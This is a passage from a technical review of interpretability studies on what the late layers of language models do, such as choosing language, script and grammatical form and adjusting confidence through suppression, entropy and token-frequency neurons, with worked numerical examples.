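Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. An even spread over about 16,000 tokens has an entropy of fourteen bits, and an even spread over two to four tokens has one to two bits. Token energy measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the rows of the unembedding, on a scale where the rows themselves average 100%. Up to layer 70, most of the state therefore points in directions that matter little for the logits. A good part of it still does at the top layer, which fits Kaplan's finding that the last state contains more than the next token.

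If "flower" and "花" count as one content group, the group gains most of its probability soon after the middle layer, and the late layers mostly move probability from one word to the other. This is a very clear case of late layers changing form. It also conflicts with the refinement view on timing, because the token that the model finally outputs does not rank first until the last eighth of the layers.

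Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama-2 work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because so much of the training data was English. They think this is more likely than Llama-2 translating French into English and then English into Chinese. For example, suppose the first entry of a two-entry hidden state measures how strongly it represents a flower, and the second measures how strongly the context indicates a Chinese word. Let the unembedding row for "flower" be (1, −1) and the row for "花" be (0.7, 1), and ignore normalisation. A middle-layer state of (5, 0) gives "flower" a logit of 5 and "花" a logit of 3.5, so the English word is about 4.5 times as probable. If a late layer adds (0, 2), the logits become 3 and 5.5, and the Chinese word is about 12 times as probable. The flower entry stays at 5, so the more probable word changes from English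 to Chinese without any layer translating one into the other.

An intervention supports the claim that these English-looking directions carry the content. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small". The Jacobian lens shows "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, next to the Chinese answer 大. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长, the Chinese for "long". This doesn't show whether the model translates from English or uses shared concepts, because the answer would change in either case.

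Other results favour shared concepts, or at least make English look less essential. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) cites work on models trained heavily on Japanese, whose middle layers switch between English and Japanese depending on the target language, so an English phase seems to reflect the training data. Tokenization also matters. When Wendler's team asked Llama-2 to repeat a word, the probability of the English word still rose first for most languages, but for Chinese the two rose together. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

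The tasks are simple and the words are mostly nouns, so the results could differ for ordinary multilingual writing. The logit lens also often misses information in early layers, so the model may have identified the flower well before layer 40. If the lens is biased towards English, that could explain why "flower" ranks above "花" in the middle layers, but not why it ranks above "mountain".

### Choosing a script

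Hindi speakers write their language in both Devanagari and Latin letters. Switching between the two changes neither the meaning nor the words, so script is even more purely a matter of form than language is. Gurgurov and colleagues first looked at transliteration, where the model rewrites a word in another script. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the Latin-letter pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in its upper layers before the Devanagari output. They found this intermediate stage, at varying rates, in the last ten layers of all five models they tested and for every target script.

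These pieces spell the sound of the word, not its English translation. The middle layers therefore do not always hold a meaning. They seem to hold whatever has to stay constant in the task, which in transliteration is mostly the pronunciation.

To find the attention heads that determine the script in Llama-3.1-8B, they ran the same sentences in both scripts and copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. A few heads in layers 20 to 30 (the model has 32) pushed the output strongly towards Devanagari. Copying the outputs of the five strongest heads at every step of a new reply changed its script from Latin to Devanagari for all 70 test prompts, while copying those of five random heads changed it for none. When they copied the five strongest heads' outputs only for the first token, 36% of the replies switched, so the model apparently determines the script repeatedly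 as it writes.

Switching replies from Devanagari to Latin script was harder. Copying the same heads switched 77% of replies, but setting the ten strongest heads to zero switched only 20%, which means that other components can usually maintain Devanagari. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that Latin script is the default and that a small set of late heads overrides it. The heads also work for scripts that were not used to find them, such as Cyrillic and Greek.

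This is causal evidence that late layers control form, and it doesn't rely on a lens. But the heads range from about two thirds of the way up the model to the next-to-last layer, so this control isn't confined to a short final stage. The experiment also measured only the script, so the flip rate would be the same if a late layer both chose Devanagari and supplied part of the answer.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

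The hardest form changes to classify are those that depend on a word the model has not written yet. Entrants in a 2023 interpretability hackathon studied one of these, the choice between "a" and "an", in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They had trouble finding a prompt that led the model to produce "an". In the prompt they ended up using, the narrator picks a pear from a pear tree and then climbs an apple tree, and the text stops after a second "picked". GPT-2 Large continues it with "an" 64% of the time. If "lemon" replaces "apple", "a" becomes more likely than "an".

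They saved activations from the apple run and copied them into the lemon run, one layer at a time. Information about the apple reached the word "picked" at around layer 26 (counting from 0), three quarters of the way up. The MLP in layer 31, at 89% of the depth, then had a large effect on the choice of article. Copying the activation of a single neuron in that MLP restored 50% of the logit difference between "an" and "a", about as much as copying the MLP's whole output (49%). The neuron's output vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "an", so the neuron raises that token's logit directly.

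This evidence shows the order of events at one position, which average layers for parts of speech can't show. The fruit appears before the article, as the conversion view predicts. But attention brings in the fruit in the second half of the model, so the broad claim about source fails at "picked", even though "apple" was in the prompt all along. Only the last few layers fit the view that form is settled after content.

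This example is also only one prompt, and GPT-2 Large isn't very good at predicting "an". In about ten million tokens of varied text, "an" occurred 12,000 times, and the model made it the top prediction only 1,500 times. The next noun may often be too hard to predict, in which case "a" is more likely to be right.

### Making verbs agree with their subjects

Agreement between subject and verb is easier to study, because the subject is already in the text. "Is" and "are" are forms of the same verb, so choosing between them is a matter of form. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, tested GPT-2 models of 6 to 48 layers on sentence openings such as "The athlete", after which "confuses" is right and "confuse" is wrong. For each opening, let

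y = p(wrong form) / p(right form)

They then gave one neuron the activation it would have had with a subject of the other number ("The athletes"), left everything else alone, and measured

effect = y after the change / y before − 1

If the change raises y from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is 2. Changing the subject instead of a neuron gives effects of 1,000 to 5,000 when the verb comes right after the subject, so the models give the correct verb form a much higher probability than the incorrect one.

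When subject and verb are adjacent, the effect of the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer rises all the way to the top layer. When anything separates them, even one adverb, the effect peaks in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then drops to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones. On this reading, the last layers contribute to agreement only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

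The drop may have a more mundane explanation. If the experiment changed neurons only at the subject's position, the effect would have to reach zero by the last layer, because neurons there can't influence any other position. This would also explain why a single adverb is enough, since the model then predicts the verb at the adverb instead of the subject. In that case, the drop shows when information about number has left the subject, and the last layers might still be using it where the model predicts the verb.

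Later studies that traced the route suggest that they do. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that in Pythia 1B, a 16-layer model, one attention head in layer 13 (again counting from 0) carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. Neurons at that position then promote or suppress particular verb forms. They need the head's output, so they must be in the last three layers. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes the same two steps in English and Spanish. A head writes the number in a single direction, and later neurons respond to that direction. One of these neurons promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive and singular forms when its activation is negative.

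Even a very small model separates the steps. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of Pythia-70M, identifies different features for "plural noun", "plural matrix subject" (the subject of the main clause) and "generate a plural verb". The last of these is a simple example of converting a concept into a token. The singular counterparts work less well, which suggests that the model treats singular as the default. Finlayson's team had also found stronger agreement for plural subjects.

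*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), however, reports no single circuit whose removal greatly harms agreement, perhaps because several layers compute the subject's number redundantly. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) removed the 1% of hidden-state entries most responsive to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they removed random entries, but by only 0.76% in one model. Finding a clear circuit for number in one model is therefore weak evidence about the depth at which another model determines it.

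Language models process some grammar well before the last layers. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the verb "liked" already has its object ("who"), so a full stop can follow it but "her" can't. If "that" replaces "who", "her" can follow. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) found that Pythia 1B moves this information to the verb at around layer 7, halfway through the model, mostly through a few attention heads in layers 7 and 9. Later MLPs turn it into output. They found no common route for the information behind words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negation, a question or something similar before them. In one construction with "no", that information moved even earlier than layer 7.

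| What the model fits to the text | Model | Depth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instead of English | Llama-2-70B | From 89% | Logit lens |
| Devanagari instead of Latin script | Llama-3.1-8B | 66–97% | Patching of heads |
| "An" instead of "a" | GPT-2 Large | 89% | Patching of one neuron |
| Number of the verb | Pythia 1B | From 88% | Circuit analysis |
| Whether a verb still needs an object | Pythia 1B | From 50% | Patching |

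Most of these studies put the switch in form in roughly the last eighth of the model, which is decent support for the claim about kind for the final layers. None of them can establish that claim for the second half. They show that late layers work on form, but they don't rule out that those layers also do other work. For example, an experiment that compares "is" with "are" will find the layers that choose between the two, but it won't detect another late layer changing the verb from "is" to "has".

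They also show that matching a word's form to the context can require new information. In Pythia 1B, the verb's position has no information about whether the subject is singular or plural until a late attention head moves it there. "Adjusting" the probabilities is a slightly misleading description, because the right adjustment depends on information the layer must first get from the context.

### The workspace and motor bands in Claude

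Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers an account of where conversion begins. It divides the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. The Jacobian lens shows little of interest in about the first 38% of the model's depth. From there to about 92%, it shows what the paper calls a workspace, a small set of concepts that need not be words from the input or the next token. In the "motor" layers above 92%, the lens instead shows the output the model is about to produce. The names "workspace" and "motor" are analogies with the brain.

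In one example, the researchers told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. At the "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. In another example, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "night", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped in "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". So the workspace already held the line's last word at the start of the line, and Claude's choice of an earlier word depended on it.

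Four measurements of the lens's readings locate the bands.

- Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's top prediction is among the lens's top tokens. It is near zero in most of the early layers, rises slowly through the workspace, and jumps in the last few layers.
- Excess kurtosis shows whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. It is the average fourth power of the scores' distances from their mean, measured in standard deviations, minus 3, and it is zero for a bell curve. If one token in a thousand scored 10 and the others 0, it would be about 995. It starts to rise about a third of the way up and falls in the last few layers.
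- Autocorrelation shows whether the same token stays on top from one position to nearby ones, compared with shuffled positions. It is high in the middle band, where a topic can persist over a passage, and low at both ends.
- Dimensionality is the share of the stream's dimensions that the lens's token directions need to cover most of their variation. It is small at first, which means that the directions for different words largely overlap. It rises sharply at the start of the workspace and again, by less, near the top.

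All four depend on the lens, so a change in the lens could look like a change in the model. The researchers also checked the lower boundary without the lens, by measuring the hidden states directly. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and added a blend of two countries' input vectors at the end. In early layers, the hidden state shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it switched abruptly from one country to the other.

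The upper boundary has no such check, though it needs one more than the lower boundary does. Near the top, a state has few attention layers left through which to affect later positions, so the Jacobian lens almost has to become a lens for the next token. This is less of a worry because the paper reports that its results hold qualitatively when the lens includes only effects on the current output. The exact figure still deserves some caution, since the analysis sampled 25 layers, about four percentage points of depth apart. The motor band begins close to where Llama-2 switches to Chinese, which is mildly reassuring.

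### What survives without the workspace

To find out what the workspace does, the researchers removed it. They found the ten lens directions most active in the hidden state at every position, over a range of layers, and erased the state's component along each. They skipped the directions for any token among the model's top ten predictions, so that the ablation would affect unspoken concepts and not the words Claude was about to write. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

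Accuracy on two-step factual questions fell to near zero under the heavy version. Translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets dropped well below the level of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment labelling and grammaticality judgements barely changed. On ordinary text, Claude's top prediction changed at far fewer positions than on the two-step questions. Where it did change, Claude's output stayed fluent but became generic, as if information about the passage's topic had been lost.

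This suggests that grammar mostly bypasses the workspace, and more targeted tests support this. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer about the language but hardly any of the continuations. Similarly, the word "past" appeared in the lens when Claude was asked when a passage's events took place, but never when it correctly continued a passage in the past tense.

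Claude seems to represent language and tense alongside the concepts, in directions that the lens doesn't show. Similarly, in the toy example, one entry held the flower and another held the need for Chinese. The late layers may combine concepts and form, but the information about form need not arrive late. The simplest version of the conversion view, in which the model first works with pure concepts and only later adds the form, is therefore probably wrong.

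### Does the workspace rule out refinement in the second half?

By Anthropic's figures, the workspace takes up more than four fifths of the second half of the model. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the current prediction. If Claude reasons in the workspace, the two claims look incompatible.

The Llama experiments and Anthropic's interventions disagree partly because they measure different things. The workspace starts 38% of the way through the layers, so some of its most important work may happen before the halfway point, and we can learn little about the second half alone from an ablation that starts at 38%. The Llama experiments also skipped one layer at a time. A concept written by many earlier layers would remain if any one of them were skipped, and later layers could still use it. Anthropic's interventions erase or swap the concept across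 a range of layers, which should do far more damage even if the two models work the same way.

One result is harder to reconcile with this view. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" and had it answer without writing out any steps. In the lens, 21 reached first place at about 71% of the depth, 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed the order. In this case, layers well into the second half of the model used one result to compute the next. In Llama, by contrast, skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the later layers did, even for maths problems.

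The models and the problems both differ. A sum that a model has to finish in a single pass needs more internal steps per token than a word problem with the working written out. Anthropic's ablation supports this, since Claude's scores on grade-school maths held up much better when it could write down its steps. Redundancy could also hide some of the dependence in Llama. Skipping several neighbouring layers at once in the same model, on sums with and without written steps, would do much to settle the question.

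For now, the claim that the whole second half of Claude's layers only refines predictions is hard to defend. The weaker claim that it does so for most tokens is easier to defend. On ordinary text, erasing the most active workspace concepts usually doesn't change the top prediction, so at most positions Claude either doesn't need those concepts or has already used them. At the positions where it does need them, erasing them often changes the content of the prediction.

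## The view that late layers suppress candidates and set confidence

On the confidence view, once earlier layers have made "Rome" the most likely next token, late layers mostly adjust its probability and seldom change which token is most likely.

Training favors suppressing candidates and adjusting confidence, because the loss depends on the probabilities of tokens as well as their order. Suppose that a year comes next in 80% of contexts of a certain kind, and the model gives years a total probability of 0.99 in all of them. Its average loss on whether a year comes next is 0.93. If a late layer lowers the logit of every year by 3.2, the total probability falls to 0.80 and the average loss to 0.50. The prediction gets slightly worse in the 80% of contexts where a year follows, but much better in the other 20%. A component can therefore be useful even if it usually lowers the probability of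 the right answer, and researchers have found several that do.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues based their account of the late layers partly on experiments in which they damaged models. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they deleted one layer at a time or swapped it with the next one. They then compared the output with the intact model's on text from the Pile, a large and varied collection. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

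Deleting or swapping layers did the most damage at the two ends of the stack. Doing either to the first layer ruined every model, spreading its probabilities over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one.

This robustness would be expected if most layers make small improvements to a shared estimate. But a second measurement suggests that the late layers are less interchangeable than this would imply. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, Lad and colleagues compared what each MLP added to the residual stream before and after a swap. In the first half of the model, an MLP that ran one place early tended to produce output closer to that of the layer it displaced than to its own usual output. In the second half, MLPs kept adding their usual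 output wherever they ran, and it was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' output. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a transition from iterative refinement to more specialised work, which would place refinement in the strict sense mainly in the first half of the model.

From these and other measurements, the paper proposes four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
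| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and deletion is disastrous |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning in context | Semantic features become easier to decode, but the logit lens shows no clear prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate tokens | Logit-lens readings narrow and approach the output |
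| Residual sharpening | Removes features that are no longer useful and finishes the distribution | Neurons that suppress tokens multiply, and MLP outputs grow |

One test used as evidence for the second stage took pairs of sentences that shared a word, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". A simple classifier used the hidden states to predict whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences, and it did best in the middle layers. In those layers, the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens, so the model apparently represented the word's meaning before it had a confident prediction.

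In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) add Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 and keep the four stages. They caution that the stages describe averages and that individual tokens may take different paths. The stages therefore don't rule out that, for some tokens, the model is still finding the answer in the last layers.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

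The evidence for the last two stages comes largely from counts of two types of neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, identified these types from the weights alone. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed output vector to the stream. The cosine between that vector and a token's row of the unembedding shows whether the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. The shape of the distribution of these cosines, about 50,000 per neuron, shows what type of neuron it is.

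Kurtosis, which Anthropic applied to the Jacobian lens, is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. Skew, the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations, shows whether those tokens are above or below the mean. The values below are for three hypothetical neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

| Effect of the neuron | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Raises 250 tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | 14 | 195 |
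| Lowers 250 tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | −14 | 195 |
| Raises half the tokens by 1, lowers the other half by 1 | 0 | −2 |

In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found what they call a prediction neuron, which makes the numbers from 1700 to 2050 more likely; a suppression neuron, which makes tokens containing an opening parenthesis less likely; and a partition neuron, which makes tokens beginning with a space more likely and all others less likely.

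They compared five GPT2-medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about the halfway point until close to the end, where the mix shifted suddenly toward suppression neurons. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, which might have produced the pattern, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models and got largely the same result.

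Lad and colleagues applied the method to 16 models. The share of prediction neurons peaks at about 85% of the depth, and its rise coincides with the steepest fall in KL divergence between the logit-lens reading and the final output. Over roughly the last tenth of the layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them, while the reading continues to approach the output, sometimes faster than before. In Microsoft's best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, several times the shares in GPT-2 or Pythia.

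The examples of parentheses and leading spaces show that some neurons in the late layers adjust form, but not that most do. Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons with several hundred automatic tests, many of which check spelling or grammar, such as whether a token contains a digit or is all in capitals. Such tests detect a neuron for digits much more easily than one for, say, capital cities.

### Does suppression sharpen the prediction?

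The obvious guess about suppression neurons is that they remove wrong candidates. However, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons fire far more often when the next token really does belong to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers years, for example, tends to fire just before a year. They suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons act on the same set of tokens, and the errors of the individual neurons may partly cancel, which would give a better-calibrated probability for the whole set. (A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8.)

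A test by Lad and colleagues fits this idea. They trained classifiers on the activations of 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. This shows that the neurons carry information about the ending, though a classifier can use information that the model doesn't.

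Suppression can concentrate the probabilities, as the name "residual sharpening" implies, but whether it does depends on which candidate a neuron lowers. An example with three candidates shows this.

| | First | Second | Third | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits |
| After lowering the first candidate's logit by 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.46 bits |
| After lowering the second candidate's logit by 1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.09 bits |

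Suppressing the most likely token flattens the distribution, at least if that token doesn't end up much less likely than the new top token, whereas suppressing a competing token sharpens it. If suppression neurons mostly fire when their tokens are likely, they may flatten the distribution as often as they sharpen it.

Lad and colleagues tested for sharpening by running blocks of five layers with each layer repeated once. Repeating layers in the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating layers 80–90% of the way up also improved benchmark scores. But repeating a layer that promotes the leading token would also sharpen the distribution, so the test can't distinguish suppression from promotion. The entropy of logit-lens readings generally falls towards the top of these models, with exceptions such as the late drop in the answer's probability that Haviv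 and colleagues found for facts in GPT-2 medium. "Sharpening" therefore describes the usual net change, but not everything the final layers do.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons flatten the whole distribution without targeting any token. Gurnee and colleagues found one while studying neurons with large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them through training probably does something useful. This neuron, in the last layer of GPT2-medium, had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. When they fixed its activation at high values, the entropy rose a lot but the order of the tokens hardly changed. A neuron in the layer below, with an output vector pointing almost the opposite way, lowered the entropy. They were cautious about the explanation because a higher activation of the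 first neuron sometimes reduced the entropy instead.

Stolfo and colleagues then worked out the four-step mechanism, mainly in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model whose hidden states have 768 entries.

1. The unembedding nearly ignores some directions. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into 768 perpendicular input directions and gives the factor by which it stretches each. For about the last dozen, that factor is close to zero, so a hidden state can move a long way along them with almost no direct effect on the logits.
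2. The output vectors of entropy neurons lie almost entirely in these directions.
3. When such a neuron becomes more active, it therefore makes the hidden state longer without favouring any token.
4. The final normalisation divides the state by its new, larger size, which shrinks all the gaps between logits by the same factor.

For example, suppose a hidden state has length 100 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 48 at right angles to it. The new length is 111, so every gap shrinks by 10%. A token that led another by 4 now leads by 3.6, which makes it about 37 times as probable as the other, down from 55. In the reweighting rule for layer readings, the neuron changes s and leaves d close to zero.

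To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once with the final normalisation working as usual and once with its divisor frozen at its original value.

total effect = average |change in loss|

direct effect = average |change in loss| with the divisor frozen

share through the norm = 1 − direct effect / total effect

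If holding a neuron's activation fixed changes the loss by 0.010 on average (the total effect), but by only 0.002 when the normalization divisor is also frozen (the direct effect), then 80% of the total effect goes through the norm. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the direct effect was much smaller for the six entropy neurons.

| Model | Approximate share of entropy neurons' effect that goes through the norm |
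|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | 30–40% |

In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect remains when the divisor is frozen, so these neurons must also change the gaps between particular tokens' scores. Training methods may account for some of the difference between models. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M and found that the unembedding's weakest directions had less effect on the output in the version trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

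The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model gives a wrong token a high probability. In one text, the model incorrectly predicted with high probability that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

The neuron also responds to context. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. When they capped the neuron's activation in the second copy at its average from the first, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads in the middle layers that detect repetition reversed most of the rise in the neuron's activation. In this case, a late component adjusts the probabilities to suit the context without changing their ranking, as the hypothesis describes, but it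 relies on earlier layers to detect the repetition.

### Token frequency neurons

When a model is uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token in proportion to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues tested whether Pythia 410M does this, since its training text is public and they could count the tokens. The model's output was closer to the overall token frequencies when its entropy was higher.

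They then looked for neurons that control this distance. If f(t) is the frequency of token t, a neuron that adds a × log f(t) to every logit changes the probabilities to

p′(t) ∝ p(t) × f(t)^a

Positive values of a favour common tokens, and negative values favour rare ones. In a test similar to the one for entropy neurons, the researchers set each neuron in the last layer to its average activation and measured the change in loss, then measured it again after cancelling any change in the logits along the direction of log f. For some neurons, this removed much of the effect on loss. The researchers describe five of these neurons in detail and report others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

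One of these neurons brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. One would expect the reverse, but Stolfo and colleagues explain that Pythia 410M on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants.

Unlike a change in the norm, a shift towards word frequency can easily change the leading token. Suppose "otter" has a probability of 0.50 and "the" has 0.30, and "the" is 10,000 times as common in the training text. With a = 0.1, the probability of "the" relative to "otter" rises by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.6 to 1.5, so "the" becomes the leading token. The effects of these neurons on confidence and ranking are therefore harder to separate than those of entropy neurons.

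### Copy suppression

Attention heads can suppress tokens too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, since words often repeat within a text. L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

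Two properties of the head's weights produce this behaviour. First, the head attends most strongly to earlier occurrences of whatever token the model is currently predicting. In an idealised test, 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary matched most strongly with themselves. Second, the head lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token is among the ten whose scores fall most when the head attends to it.

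To find out how much of the head's work this explains, they replaced everything else that it does with averages and kept only its suppression of repeated tokens that the model was predicting. They then measured how far the output moved from the original:

share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with the reduced head) / (KL divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

On ordinary web text, the result was 76.9%. This is unusually strong evidence about what a single component does, because it covers general text, not just a few chosen prompts. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia.

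Most heads in GPT-2 Small lower the entropy of the output and make the model more overconfident, while L10H7 does the opposite. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether L10H7 developed to prevent overconfidence or to stop naive copying, with better calibration as a side effect. The distinction matters for the hypothesis because stopping a wrong copy often requires changing the model's answer, while preventing overconfidence doesn't.

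### Late MLPs and self-repair

*Copy Suppression* also partly explains why, in ablation studies, other components often compensate when a researcher removes an important one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind. It used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked how much each layer added to the logit of the token that the model finally ranked first.

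In the intact model, late MLPs often lowered the answer's logit. When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of an attention layer that promoted the answer with its output from a different prompt, a later attention layer promoted the answer more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs also lowered the logit less than usual. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. At that rate, removing an attention layer that normally adds 3 to the logit of "baseball" would lower that logit by only about 0.9.

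The 2022 paper that first reported this backup behaviour, in GPT-2 Small, suggested that dropout caused it, since a model that loses random parts during training has to learn to work without them. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed the same behaviour.

Copy suppression produces some of this repair automatically. McDougall and colleagues used sentences such as one in which John and Mary visit a shop, Mary hands some milk to someone, and the model has to supply the name "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, and L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer partly suppress it. When the three copying heads are removed, the suppressing heads have much less to suppress. This drop in suppression accounted for 39% of the repair. Much of the rest came from backup heads that begin to copy the name.

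Self-repair weakens the argument from robustness. If "baseball" stays in first place after a layer is deleted, the layer may have contributed nothing to the answer, or it may have contributed a lot and later components made up for the loss. Neither the deletion results of Lad and colleagues nor the layer-skipping results of Csordás and colleagues can distinguish these cases. Both sets of results are less ambiguous for the final layers, because few layers remain after them to repair the damage.

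### Newer models and instruction tuning

Much of the evidence on individual components comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, but Llama, Qwen and most other recent models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two numbers computed from the hidden state. This product can be strongly negative, and then a neuron whose weights seem to promote years suppresses them. The sign of the skew is therefore not enough to distinguish prediction neurons from suppression neurons in these models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also checks whether the neuron's two input vectors point in similar or opposite directions. Lad and colleagues describe their classification as using only kurtosis and skew, so for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, their combined counts of prediction and suppression neurons are more reliable than the split between the two. The gated-neuron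 study also found two entropy neurons in the last layer of its model, which suggests that gated models have this mechanism too.

Early and middle layers also cancel some of the output of the layers before them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compared the updates of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma, each update tends to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Doubling one layer's update in Llama 3.1 8B made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the effect is causal at least in that model.

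The paper suggests that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. As an illustration, after the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. The paper doesn't test this idea directly. If it is right, the model removes many of the wrong candidates well before the final layers, while they are still features and not yet tokens.

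GPT-2 and Phi don't show this reversal between neighbouring layers, although GPT-2 has copy suppression and Phi has the highest share of suppression neurons. The reversal is therefore probably separate from these other forms of suppression. It emerges during pretraining and persists in instruction-tuned models. *The Convergence Gap* found that predictions settle later in instruction-tuned models, which could be because the late layers do more to adjust confidence or because they do more to change content. Swapping whole MLPs between the tuned and pretrained versions doesn't distinguish these explanations.

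### Is lowering a wrong candidate a matter of fit or of content?

Under the hypothesis, late layers can raise or lower the total probability of settled content, but they rarely make different content the most probable. Whether a component fits the hypothesis depends on which of three operations it performs.

| Operation | Example | Can it change the leading token? | Does the hypothesis cover it? |
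|---|---|---|---|
| Changing confidence without changing rank | An entropy neuron acting through the norm | No | Yes |
| Moving towards or away from word frequency | A token frequency neuron | Yes, if the frequencies differ enough | Only while the leading content stays the same |
| Demoting a particular token or set | L10H7, suppression neurons | Yes, if the lead is small | Only while the leading content stays the same |

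The first operation supports the hypothesis most clearly, though it has little to do with grammar or wording. In LLaMA2 7B, removing the variation in a last-layer entropy neuron's activation changed the entropy noticeably but hardly ever changed the top prediction. Only neurons that act almost entirely through the norm perform the operation in its pure form, and the figures for Pythia and Gemma show that not all entropy neurons act this way.

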